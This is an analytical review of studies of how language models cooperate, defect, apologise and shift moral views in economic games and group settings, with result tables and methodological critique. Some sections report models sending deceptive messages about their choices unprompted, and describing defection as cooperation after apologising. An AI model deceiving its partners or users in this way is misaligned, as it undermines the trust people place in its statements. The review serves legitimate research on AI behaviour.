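Players can also make defection less profitable by sanctioning each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game that earlier researchers had designed for people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions, then contributed up to 20 tokens to that institution's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before its members split it equally. Only one institution had sanctions, which let members pay a token to give another member one token or take three away.

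Small punishments would be enough to deter a selfish player. If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them, but loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it (author's arithmetic). But each punisher spends its own tokens on a benefit that everyone shares, so a selfish agent would rather leave the punishing to others.

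Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer. They found four kinds of group path:

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Path over 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | Rising |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | Rising |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | Rising |
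| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | Rising |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | Flat |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | Flat |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | Falling |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and only Llama-3.3-70B matched them. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model, including Llama-3.3-70B, preferred rewards. That preference may matter, because several models' contributions fell in Bin Tareaf's game, which offered punishment but no rewards.

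The paper concludes that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, and none of them did as well as the four models without reasoning training. However, only o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini on high effort free-rode heavily, and the results for the last two come from single runs. More reasoning effort also raised o3-mini's average contribution from 9.3 to 12.6, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself reduces cooperation.

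The experiments date from January to March 2025, and later results suggest the contrast is less general. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games, recent models without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it, and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned similar amounts under most mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues found that thinking variants were no less cooperative on average across six group games.

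GPT-4o took part in both studies, and its one-shot play would have poorly predicted its play with sanctions. It contributed about 20% of the time in the one-shot public goods game, but gave 13.7 of 20 tokens and never free-rode in the game with institutions. Higher returns on contributions can't explain the increase, because a contributed unit returned 0.5 to the contributor in the first game and only about 0.23 in the second when all seven agents shared an institution. The second game had sanctions and further rounds, and its prompt didn't tell the agents to maximise their own points. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered most.

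### Trust games with older chatbots

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and repeated play by the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. The tests ran between November 2023 and January 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Senders had 12 points and could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the amount passed was then tripled. The chatbots played this once, or six times with the same partner. The human data came from 82 women in an earlier experiment.

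The table gives the share of their points that receivers returned, using only the first round of the repeated game.

| Player | One-shot game | Repeated game, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% |
| Claude | 23% | 21% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% |

In the one-shot game, all three chatbots returned more than people did. In the repeated game, Claude and Bard returned less than people, because people doubled the share they returned and the two chatbots did not. The one-shot game therefore did not predict how Claude and Bard compared with people under repetition.

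Human senders also responded to their partners, passing on about 14% more in the next round when a receiver returned 10% more. ChatGPT-4 and Bard showed almost no such response as senders, and Claude sent slightly less after a generous return. This may be partly because in each query a chatbot played both sides of five complete games, so it had no separate partner to react to.

Ou and colleagues also compared human players who had given less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game with those who had given at least 15. In the one-shot trust game, the low givers returned 18% and the high givers 20%. In the repeated game, they returned 28% and 37%. Dictator giving therefore distinguished people better in the repeated game, and both groups responded about equally strongly to their partners' behaviour.

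### Telling a model that its partner is similar

A model's one-shot choice can also change with what it is told about its partner, even if the payoffs stay the same. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100.

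With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models moved from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, usually switching completely by 60% to 80%. The six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all at the highest levels. GPT-4o randomised throughout.

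Many of the models' written explanations contain the same calculation. If the partner makes the same choice as the model with probability *s* and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*s* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. Kundu and colleagues tested this reasoning by raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, which lowers the threshold to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate at lower levels of similarity.

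Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory favors defecting because the partner chooses separately, so a model's choice can't cause the partner to cooperate, and defecting earns one point more whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini's explanations tend to follow this view. Evidential decision theory instead counts a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do.

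Some models cooperated on weaker grounds than either theory would accept. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. When the score was based on the models' actual answers, they cooperated about 2% of the time if it measured agreement on a very difficult exam and about 73% if it measured agreement on moral questions (author's arithmetic from the average payoffs).

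The models cooperated much less readily in a three-player public goods game than in the prisoner's dilemma. The calculated similarity threshold for cooperation is one half in both games, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. A model's choice in a two-player game, even with full information about its partner's similarity, therefore poorly predicted its choice with two partners.

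## Stated strategies, promises and values against what agents do together

A model's statements are another individual measure. Researchers have compared written strategies, promises to cooperate and ratings of moral claims with what agents then do in pairs or groups.

### From a written plan to a program

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, models write strategies, some collective and some selfish, and then turn them into code that plays for them. The prompt describes the opponents as independent strategies from other AI systems. Players are anonymous, so a program receives only the number of opponents that cooperated in each earlier round.

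The researchers generated 512 strategies per attitude for each of three models in each of three games, or 9,216 in total. Every game lasts 20 rounds, and players have two options per round:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The pool doubles and everyone gets an equal share.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 units if at least half the group cooperates, and each defector gets 1 more unit either way. Here the group has to reach its target afresh each round, not once over the whole game.
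- In the common-pool game, each player takes a moderate or a double share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the double share from a full stock, nothing is left after one round.

Once the code is written, a game needs no further calls to the model, so the study could run groups of up to 256 players.

### Every history of a short game

Before putting the programs into groups, the researchers tested how each one responds to every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. Because zero to three opponents can cooperate in each round, a program can face one situation in round 1, four in round 2, 16 in round 3 and so on, up to 4,096 in round 7, for a total of 5,461. Some programs choose partly at random, so the researchers ran each situation 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. The table shows the averages.

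| Model and attitude | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

Programs written with a collective attitude cooperated more than selfish ones in every case, so the stated attitude does carry over into the code. But the averages obscure differences between models, because three quarters of the situations come from round 7, the last round, when selfish programs almost always defect. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than the other models' in every earlier round, but this barely shows in the averages of 14%, 8% and 9%.

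The choice of word also affected the strategies. In the common-pool game, all three models wrote strategies under the word "collective" that resembled the selfish strategies more than they resembled those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

### Mixing collective and selfish programs

The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from one model's programs, varying the share of collective ones. They scored each group's total earnings from 0% (the lowest possible in that game) to 100% (the highest possible).

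In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish. Groups of Claude's or GPT's programs collapsed when only about 40% of the programs were collective, and GPT's mostly selfish groups earned close to the minimum. A developer who had looked only at the collective programs' cooperation rates would have ranked Gemini last. The researchers trace Gemini's success mainly to its selfish programs, which were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in round 1.

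In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture of programs, but its groups of 64 reached only about 50% even when every program was collective. Claude's and GPT's fully collective groups did well at every size. Choosing a model by its results in groups of four would therefore have favored Gemini, which did worst in large, fully collective groups.

In the collective-risk game, too much cooperation lowered the group's total earnings. If all 64 players cooperate, the group earns 128 units. If exactly 32 cooperate, the group still earns 128 units and each of the 32 defectors earns one more, for a total of 160. Universal cooperation therefore scores 75% (author's arithmetic). Each model did best when about half its programs were collective.

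### Why large groups turned selfish

To see which attitudes would spread, the researchers simulated 512 users who each run an assistant with a particular model and attitude. In each generation, the users play four games in random groups of 4 or 64. Each then compares earnings with one random user and may copy that user's model and attitude, with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(own earnings − other's earnings))

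Earnings run from 0 to 1, so the chance of copying is 50% when two users earn the same and 73% when the gap is largest. A user who copies gets a new program drawn from the matching set, because people would rarely know exactly what someone else's assistant does. Occasional random changes keep every combination available. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Earnings score | Collective share, groups of 64 | Earnings score |
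|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games, although half of the available strategies were collective. In the collective-risk game, a group of 64 with no cooperators would score 24% (author's arithmetic), so a score of 23% means that groups almost never reached the target.

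The payoffs are part of the reason. A unit contributed to the public good returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss nearly doubles. Within any group, a defector earns one unit more per round than a cooperator. Collective users can therefore earn more than selfish ones only if they tend to be in groups where a larger share of members contribute.

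The researchers think this happens in small groups. If half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of collective users, whereas a group of 64 essentially never does. But when they raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, which should average out lucky groupings, the results hardly changed. Another possible reason is that many programs cooperate only if enough other players did. One player's cooperation can tip the count past that threshold in a group of four, but rarely will in a group of 64. The study doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

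Groups didn't always do poorly when players used programs labeled "selfish." In the common-pool game with groups of four, users of Gemini's selfish programs made up 41% of the final population, and groups still scored 91%.

The simulation also leaves out that real users might stay with a model out of habit or because switching is a nuisance. Stronger imitation generally reduced the collective share further, but the contrast between small and large groups remained. The researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast of what deployed assistants will do.

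### What reading a strategy beforehand can catch

A developer can read a written strategy, run its code against thousands of histories and reject it before it plays against another agent. That isn't possible with a model that makes a new decision each round. Writing the strategy first also separates a model's planning from its ability to follow a long record of moves, which some models do badly.

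Inspecting programs one at a time can miss problems that arise in groups. In the common-pool results, Gemini's collective programs probably looked sound in a four-player test, and problems appeared only when many of them shared one stock.

The coding step can also change the strategy. The researchers checked only that the code ran without errors, and if it didn't, the model rewrote it from the same description. They left mistakes in the logic because they wanted to measure what models really produce.

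One program printed in the study, the most typical of Gemini's collective strategies for the public goods game, shows how easily a description and its code can differ. According to the summary at the top of the code, the player defects if the number of cooperators falls below a threshold, which is two in a group of four. But the code counts only opponents. Suppose two players always defect and the other two run this program. A reader of the summary would count two cooperators and expect them to keep cooperating, but each program counts only one cooperating opponent and defects. The study doesn't report how often descriptions and code differ in this way.

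### Apologies and the next move

Agents can break a promise halfway through a game, unlike a strategy that runs as code. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after apologising in a prisoner's dilemma. They paired copies of the same model and told both how the previous round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages, both agents chose again whether to cooperate.

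Payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner got 10. In the prompt, defecting was "Option A" and cooperating was "Option B".

The study gives no overall rate at which agents kept explicit promises. The closest measure is how often an agent that had apologised cooperated on its next move:

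| Model | After its own defection | Its partner's cooperation in those games | After both defected | After being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | Rarely apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | Rarely apologised |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 48% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 20% |

Apologies from GPT-5.5 and Gemini predicted the apologising agent's next move very well, but what the pair would do much less well. After Gemini exploited its partner and apologised, it nearly always cooperated, but the partner, another copy of Gemini, defected more than half the time. A test of one agent's sincerity would miss these defections because the partner had just been exploited and so was in a different position.

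After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. Claude showed the opposite pattern after its own defection, cooperating 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. The agents chose whether to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising caused the change in cooperation, but they do show that a developer can't interpret the same words the same way for every model. Agents that gave "repair trust" as their reason also behaved very differently afterwards, depending on the model.

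In a second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take over some of its partner's penalty points, which might be expected to make the apology more reliable. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 did so in 29 of 30 games and Gemini in eight, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Mistral took points in all 30 games, but mutual cooperation followed in only one. With Claude, mutual cooperation followed in three of the 14 games where it took points and nine of the 16 where it didn't. The points have no value outside the game, and the experiment ended after the next move, so taking them was a weaker commitment than it would be for a person.

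### When "cooperation" means defecting

Sometimes an agent chose the option it had announced but had wrongly described that option as cooperation. In one game, just after defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude apologised and suggested that both "cooperate with OptionA" to minimise their penalties. The partner's message also described playing Option A as settling into cooperation. Both then chose Option A, which was the option to defect.

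Mutual defection leaves each agent worse off than mutual cooperation in all three of the study's payoff versions, so the plan could not have achieved its stated purpose. Claude kept its promise if a researcher compares the option it announced with the one it chose, but broke it if the researcher checks whether cooperative language was followed by cooperation.

In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and all 13 games then ended in mutual defection. In some messages it explicitly proposed Option A as the way to cooperate. Mistral apologised in all 30 games after being exploited, and an automatic classifier judged that its explanations encouraged mutual Option A every time. Mistral chose Option A in all 30 games, while its partner cooperated in 21.

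An agent whose actions don't match its words isn't necessarily lying. In another game between two copies of Claude, the first proposed Option B and the second proposed Option A. The first then chose A and the second chose B, so each did what the other had suggested. They may have been accommodating each other. Ufeoshi and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish persuasion from misread payoffs or from inconsistency between writing a message and choosing a move.

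### Messages sent after the choice is made

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, ruled out one of these explanations, that a model whose message named the wrong option had changed its mind after writing it. They had the model choose first and then write a message to the other player, who chose last. The prompt contained no instruction to deceive.

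The researchers tested 18 models, with 144 trials in each of five conditions. They compared a competitive game, in which misleading the other player can earn points, with conditions where it should help less or not at all:

- In one, all payoffs were zero. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in the competitive game than here.
- In another, the other player had already chosen, so the message couldn't influence anything. Again, 11 models misstated their choice more often when the message could matter.
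- The third was a "stag hunt", a game in which both players do best by choosing the same option but risk getting less if the other player doesn't. Only four models misstated their choice more often in the competitive game than in this one.

Every model sent false messages in at least some conditions. The highest rate of false messages in the competitive game was roughly 50%. One would expect this from a skilled player, because a partner could reverse messages that are always false and learn as much as from messages that are always true.

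The stag hunt is the most relevant of these games to cooperation, because neither player has anything to gain from the other's loss. Even so, in 244 trials, about 9% of the stag-hunt total (author's arithmetic), a model had chosen the safe option but announced the one that is best for both. The reverse happened in 66 trials, 27 of them from a single very small model. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves in case the partner didn't cooperate.

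Some individual measurements did help predict which models would mislead selectively. Across 17 models, those that scored higher on two reasoning tests tended to show a larger rise in false messages when they could gain by deceiving, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.59 in four of the six comparisons. Two models with reasoning training also sent false messages in the competitive game much more often than their counterparts without it.

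Reminding models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced false messages in eight of the 18. The reminder eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo but left them fairly common in Llama 3 70B. Keeping a promise when nothing is at stake is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep one it would gain by breaking.

### Moral views alone and in discussion

Values should be an easier test of forecasting, because researchers can ask one agent and a group the same questions. *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) uses 90 moral statements that a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Forty measure instrumental harm, the willingness to accept harm to some people for a greater good. The other 50 measure impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice.

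Six models answered each question alone 12 times. Groups of six, made up of either copies of one model or one agent of each model, then held 12 discussions per question. The agents spoke in turn, saw one another's answers and reasons, and gave a final rating in the fourth round. Models answering alone were also told that they were part of a group, so the discussion was the main difference between the two conditions.

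For most of the models, groups' answers differed from those the model gave alone, according to a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. Averaging the six models' separate answers didn't reliably predict the mixed group's answers either. Groups often moved towards the ends of the scale, as though agents reinforced one another's views.

In one printed discussion, agents considered whether sharing food equally with a stranger in a survival scenario is a duty, and a supervising agent passed on summaries of what the others had said. The agents began at 4, which is neutral, and moved to 5 in the second round. A forecast from their first answers would have missed this small shift.

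Erisken and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons agents gave. It labelled 62.8% of the relevant responses in Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups as convergence through peer pressure, compared with 42.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 24.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When a supervising agent was told to push the others away from their first answers, the share attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%.

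The experiment probably encouraged agreement to some extent. The prompt told agents that they could adopt an answer with a stronger rationale, and the researchers chose its wording so that most groups would settle on a single answer within four rounds. Agents with less encouragement to agree might stay closer to their own views.

Erisken and colleagues conclude that single models' answers don't predict group answers. Their test shows only that groups gave higher or lower ratings than single models, which could still leave the models in the same order. Their conclusion is therefore better supported for the level of the ratings than for their order.

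A more basic problem is that the single answers partly reflect how a model reacts to the wording, as with the slider questionnaire in reverse order. The researchers reversed both the statement and the rating scale, which should not change the score of a model with a stable view. Most models' scores for instrumental harm shifted a lot, sometimes across the neutral point. Llama was the exception, with a nearly constant score for harm, but its score for beneficence changed a lot.

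### Groups that accept more harm

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that ratings shifted in a more consistent direction. Six models rated how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. Each group talked for six rounds and tried to agree, and then each agent gave a private rating.

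In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups rated the harmful act as more acceptable than single models did. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person, ratings didn't change significantly. Pairs and groups of three didn't differ significantly overall, although GPT-4.1's ratings shifted significantly only in groups of three.

The table gives the study's estimated shift from single to group answers for each model. An estimate of 0.57 means that the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as large in a group, and 1.65 means about 5.2 times. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

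| Model | Moral dilemmas | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65* | 3.35* | −0.27 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23* | −0.43 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80* | 1.63* | −5.36* |
| QwQ | 0.69* | 2.61* | −0.77* |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68* | 1.43* | −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57* | 1.67* | −1.15* |

The last two columns use the same two concepts as MAEBE. Five of the six models became more accepting of instrumental harm in groups, which fits the results on the dilemmas. Qwen3 did not, although it had the second-largest shift on the dilemmas, so even tests of similar values can give different results about how a group will change.

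The results for impartial beneficence are harder to interpret. Keshmirian and colleagues report that it rose significantly in groups when they pooled all the models, but none of their separate estimates shows a significant rise and three show a significant fall. This matters because they attribute some of the shift to agents becoming more impartial.

Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for a greater good, which earlier research attributes to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues find that the reasons vary between language models. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a rule mainly when doing so produced the better outcome, whereas groups of Llama 3.3 agents sometimes became more favourable even to choices with worse outcomes.

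All six models shifted in the same direction on the dilemmas, so a developer could in principle forecast a group's answer better by adding a correction to the model's individual score. The correction would have to differ by model, since Gemma 3's shift was almost three times GPT-4.1's on the study's scale. It would also need testing on new dilemmas, because the impersonal ones showed no reliable shift.

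## Six group games as predictors of teamwork on scientific reports

The studies of moral views put the same questions to single agents and to groups. Kumar and colleagues (April 2026, revised October) attempt a harder forecast, using play in six economic games to predict the quality of scientific reports written by teams of agents. They make the strongest claim of any study discussed so far, that a model's scores in the games "robustly predict" how well its teams do, even after controlling for general ability.

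Copies of one model play the games in two groups, usually of five, so the study uses group tests that take little compute to forecast performance on a group task that takes much more. A positive result wouldn't show that individual measures, such as a dictator gift or a slider score, could also forecast it.

### The six games

The table gives the payoffs for ten players (author's arithmetic from the rules in the prompts).

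| Game | Each player chooses | Points each if nobody cooperates | Points each at the group's best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Effort, 0 to 10 | 0 (effort 0) | 10 (effort 10) |
| Common pool | Tokens to take, 0 to 10 | 10 (take 10) | 30 (take 0) |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, then tokens to spend on punishing others | 10 (take 10) | 30 (take 0) |
| Collective risk | Tokens to pay in, 0 to 10 in each of ten rounds | 50 on average (pay 0) | 90 (pay 1 a round) |
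| O-Ring team production | Units to withdraw for work, 0 to 10 | 0 (withdraw 0) | 14 (withdraw 6) |
| Public goods | How to split 10 tokens between keeping them and two pools | 10 (keep all) | 20 (all to the group pool) |

In the weakest-link game, a player earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 4, the nine lose 2 points each and the tenth earns 4. The tenth player would have earned 10 by matching the others, so the game tests players' trust in each other rather than their generosity.

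In the common pool game, the tokens that players leave in the pool are tripled and divided equally among all ten players. Taking a token raises the taker's payoff by 0.7 and lowers the combined payoff of the other nine by 2.7, so this game does test restraint.

The models did much better when a game required trust than when it required restraint. In the weakest-link game, 64% of results came close to the group's best outcome, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 0.5% in the common pool.

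Some of the success in the weakest-link game may come from a habit of picking high numbers. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-1B chose between 9.9 and 10 in that game, but they also took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game. Ten players who each contribute 9 tokens a round put in 900 tokens over the game, when 100 would be enough. The same habit could make these models look like ideal partners in the weakest-link game and very greedy ones in the common-pool game.

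Rewording the prompts had no detectable effect on average, but an average over many models can hide opposite shifts. In SILICA, Bin Tareaf changed the order of two options and found large shifts in individual models. The printed prompts also contain a few mistakes. For example, the public goods prompt describes a group of eight in a game with ten players, but two equal groups would have five players each.

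### Teams that write reports

In the second task, four teams of two or three agents analyse a dataset and write a report on it. The data team describes the dataset, the model team builds a statistical model, the evaluation team checks it and the writing team produces the report. The teams work in sequence and pass files to each other. A team can also message another, or ask it to do extra work or start again.

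Kumar and colleagues generated the datasets themselves, so they know the correct findings. The four topics are animal populations, faulty sensor readings, medical biomarkers and natural resource mapping. In the ecology task, for instance, a good report gives the right number of species and identifies a sudden change in how the populations behave.

All four teams share one budget of between $0.50 and $10 and pay from it for every token they read or write. The agents see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or nothing. When 30% is left, they get a warning to finish concisely, and at 15% they have to stop. Five budgets, three levels of visibility, two team sizes, four topics and two prompts make 240 possible conditions per model. Testing every condition five times on 41 models would have taken 49,200 runs, so Kumar and colleagues ran a random sample of about a third of them.

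The shared budget is the main reason to expect cooperation to matter here, but it probably seldom ran short. At the study's prices, a run with median input and output token counts costs about $0.15. Only two of the 41 models, both from the Qwen3.6 family, averaged more than the smallest budget of $0.50, and none averaged as much as $1 (author's arithmetic). Some runs may have cost much more than the average, and small budgets will have cut some short, but an earlier regression in the study showed no detectable effect of the budget on any outcome.

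The task isn't strictly a social dilemma either. The prompt gives agents no private payoff and tells them that the project fails if the money runs out before the report is finished. An agent that overspends gains nothing for itself, unlike a player who empties the common pool.

### How the regression links the two

A simple regression would use each model's average score in each game as a predictor. Kumar and colleagues add a step because those averages are noisy. The first level of their model treats the observed average of model *i* in game *g* as a noisy reading of the model's true tendency, θ:

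observed average*ᵢg* ~ Normal(θ*ᵢg*, SE*ᵢg*²)

SE, the standard error, is the spread between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. If the spread in a model's effort is 2 points, the standard error is 0.28 with 50 runs and 0.11 with 350. The method pulls the score of a model with a large standard error towards the average of all models, because an extreme score from noisy data is more likely to be due to luck.

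The second level predicts a report score *y* for model *i* in condition *k*:

y*ᵢk* ~ Normal(α + β·θ*ᵢ* + γ·x*k* + δ·b*ᵢ*, τ²)

Here θ*ᵢ* contains the model's six game tendencies, and x*k* describes the condition, such as the topic and the budget. The term b*ᵢ* contains five controls for general ability: model size, whether the model is a reasoning variant, and scores on IFEval (instruction following), MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and MATH-500 (mathematics). α is a constant, and τ is the spread that the equation leaves unexplained.

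Each β is the expected change in a report score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's game score rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. For example, a β of −0.232 for completeness means a loss of about 1.6 of the seven sections that a complete report needs.

### Which games predicted what

The first three columns of numbers come from the revised study. The last comes from the earlier regression, which covered 34 models and 1,462 conditions.

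| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness | Completeness, earlier regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 | +0.150 |
| Collective-risk contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 | −0.004 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 | −0.216 |
| Common-pool extraction | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 | +0.748 |
| Extraction with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 | −0.578 |
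| Public goods | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 | +0.001 |

In the revised study, 17 of the 18 estimates have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The exception is the estimate for common-pool extraction and completeness. If we take these estimates at face value, almost everything measured in the games predicts something about the reports.

It is much less clear whether cooperation predicts good reports. Cooperating clearly means putting in more effort in the weakest-link game and extracting less in the two common-pool games. Eight of the 17 estimates come from these three games, and more cooperative play goes with better reports in three of those eight and worse reports in the other five. Models that put in more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality.

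The abstract says that models that coordinate well in games produce better reports on all three outcomes. This matches the earlier regression, in which weakest-link effort had a positive estimate for accuracy, quality and completeness, but it doesn't match the revised regression.

Kumar and colleagues added models, conditions and a control for mathematical ability between the two regressions. The earlier version also scored the reports with text-matching rules, supplemented by language models. Any of these changes could have changed the estimates. O-Ring withdrawal is the study's most credible predictor because it is the only game score that kept its sign on all three outcomes and stayed large for two of them.

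### What O-Ring withdrawal means

The game takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Two teams of five share a pool of 200 units. Each player withdraws units to do its work and pays one point per unit. A player's quality is its withdrawal divided by 10, and a team's production is

1000 × share of the pool remaining × the five members' qualities multiplied together

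If both teams produce at least 50, each of the ten players receives 20 points. The table shows what happens when all ten make the same choice (author's arithmetic).

| Units each player withdraws | Production per team | Points each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

Players contribute by withdrawing, so a player that withdraws nothing stops its whole team. Withdrawing more than 6 units wastes points once the target is safe. The best choice is therefore in the middle of the range, but the regression fits a straight line, so a model that withdraws 3 units counts as better than one that withdraws 6.

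The result therefore has at least two readings. If most models withdraw well over 6 units, those that withdraw less are avoiding waste, and it makes sense that they also write better reports. Kumar and colleagues favour this reading by describing the score as resource conservation. If most models withdraw less than 6, the models that do more for their team write worse reports. Their conclusion that models which "withdraw from joint processes" do worse fits neither reading, because they confuse taking units for work with dropping out of the work.

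A low withdrawal can also be free-riding. If nine players withdraw 10 units each, the tenth can withdraw one and its team still produces 54.5. Everyone gets the reward, and the tenth player ends with 19 points and the others with 10. Reporting how often each model's groups reached the target, alongside the average withdrawal, would help separate restraint from free-riding.

### Intervals that are probably too narrow

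The game scores differ only between models, so the regression needs to account for other differences between models, but the printed equation has no separate term for each model. It treats two conditions run with the same model as if they provided as much information as conditions run with two different models. Kumar and colleagues did include a term for each model when they analysed play in the games themselves.

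If one model writes unusually good reports for a reason that none of the predictors captures, such as training on data analysis, all its conditions will score above the forecast. The study has about 85 conditions per model. If a fifth of the unexplained variation came from such differences between models, the intervals should be about four times as wide (author's estimate, using the standard correction for clustered data).

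After that widening, six of the 17 estimates would still exclude zero. O-Ring withdrawal would still be linked to quality and completeness, but its link to accuracy would be borderline. All three estimates for weakest-link effort would become compatible with no effect. The share of a fifth is an assumption, and adding a term for each model to the regression would give the actual share.

The models also supplied very unequal amounts of data. Granite-4.0-H-Tiny's thinking variant supplied 179 conditions, while Gemma-4-31B supplied six. The two Qwen3.6 models and the two largest Gemma 4 models are among the strongest in the set, but together they supplied only 43 conditions, about 1% of the data, so the results mostly describe smaller and older models.

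### Two common pools with opposite signs

The two largest estimates in the study have opposite signs. Models that took more from the ordinary common pool wrote better reports (+0.651), and models that took more when others could punish them wrote worse ones (−0.520). Kumar and colleagues take the contrast to mean that sensitivity to institutions matters, that is, how much a model changes its behaviour when others can punish it.

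Another explanation is that the two scores overlap. In both games, models choose how many tokens to take from the same pool, so a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. This makes it hard for a regression to separate the scores' effects, and it can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. Quality runs only from 0 to 1, so a coefficient of +0.651 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in extraction predicts a rise of about two thirds of the scale, with the other score held equal. Few real models can differ by a standard deviation on one score while staying equal on the other.

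The sum of the two estimates shows what the regression expects from a model that takes one standard deviation more in both games:

| Regression, quality scores | Common pool | With sanctions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | +0.827 | −0.632 | +0.195 |
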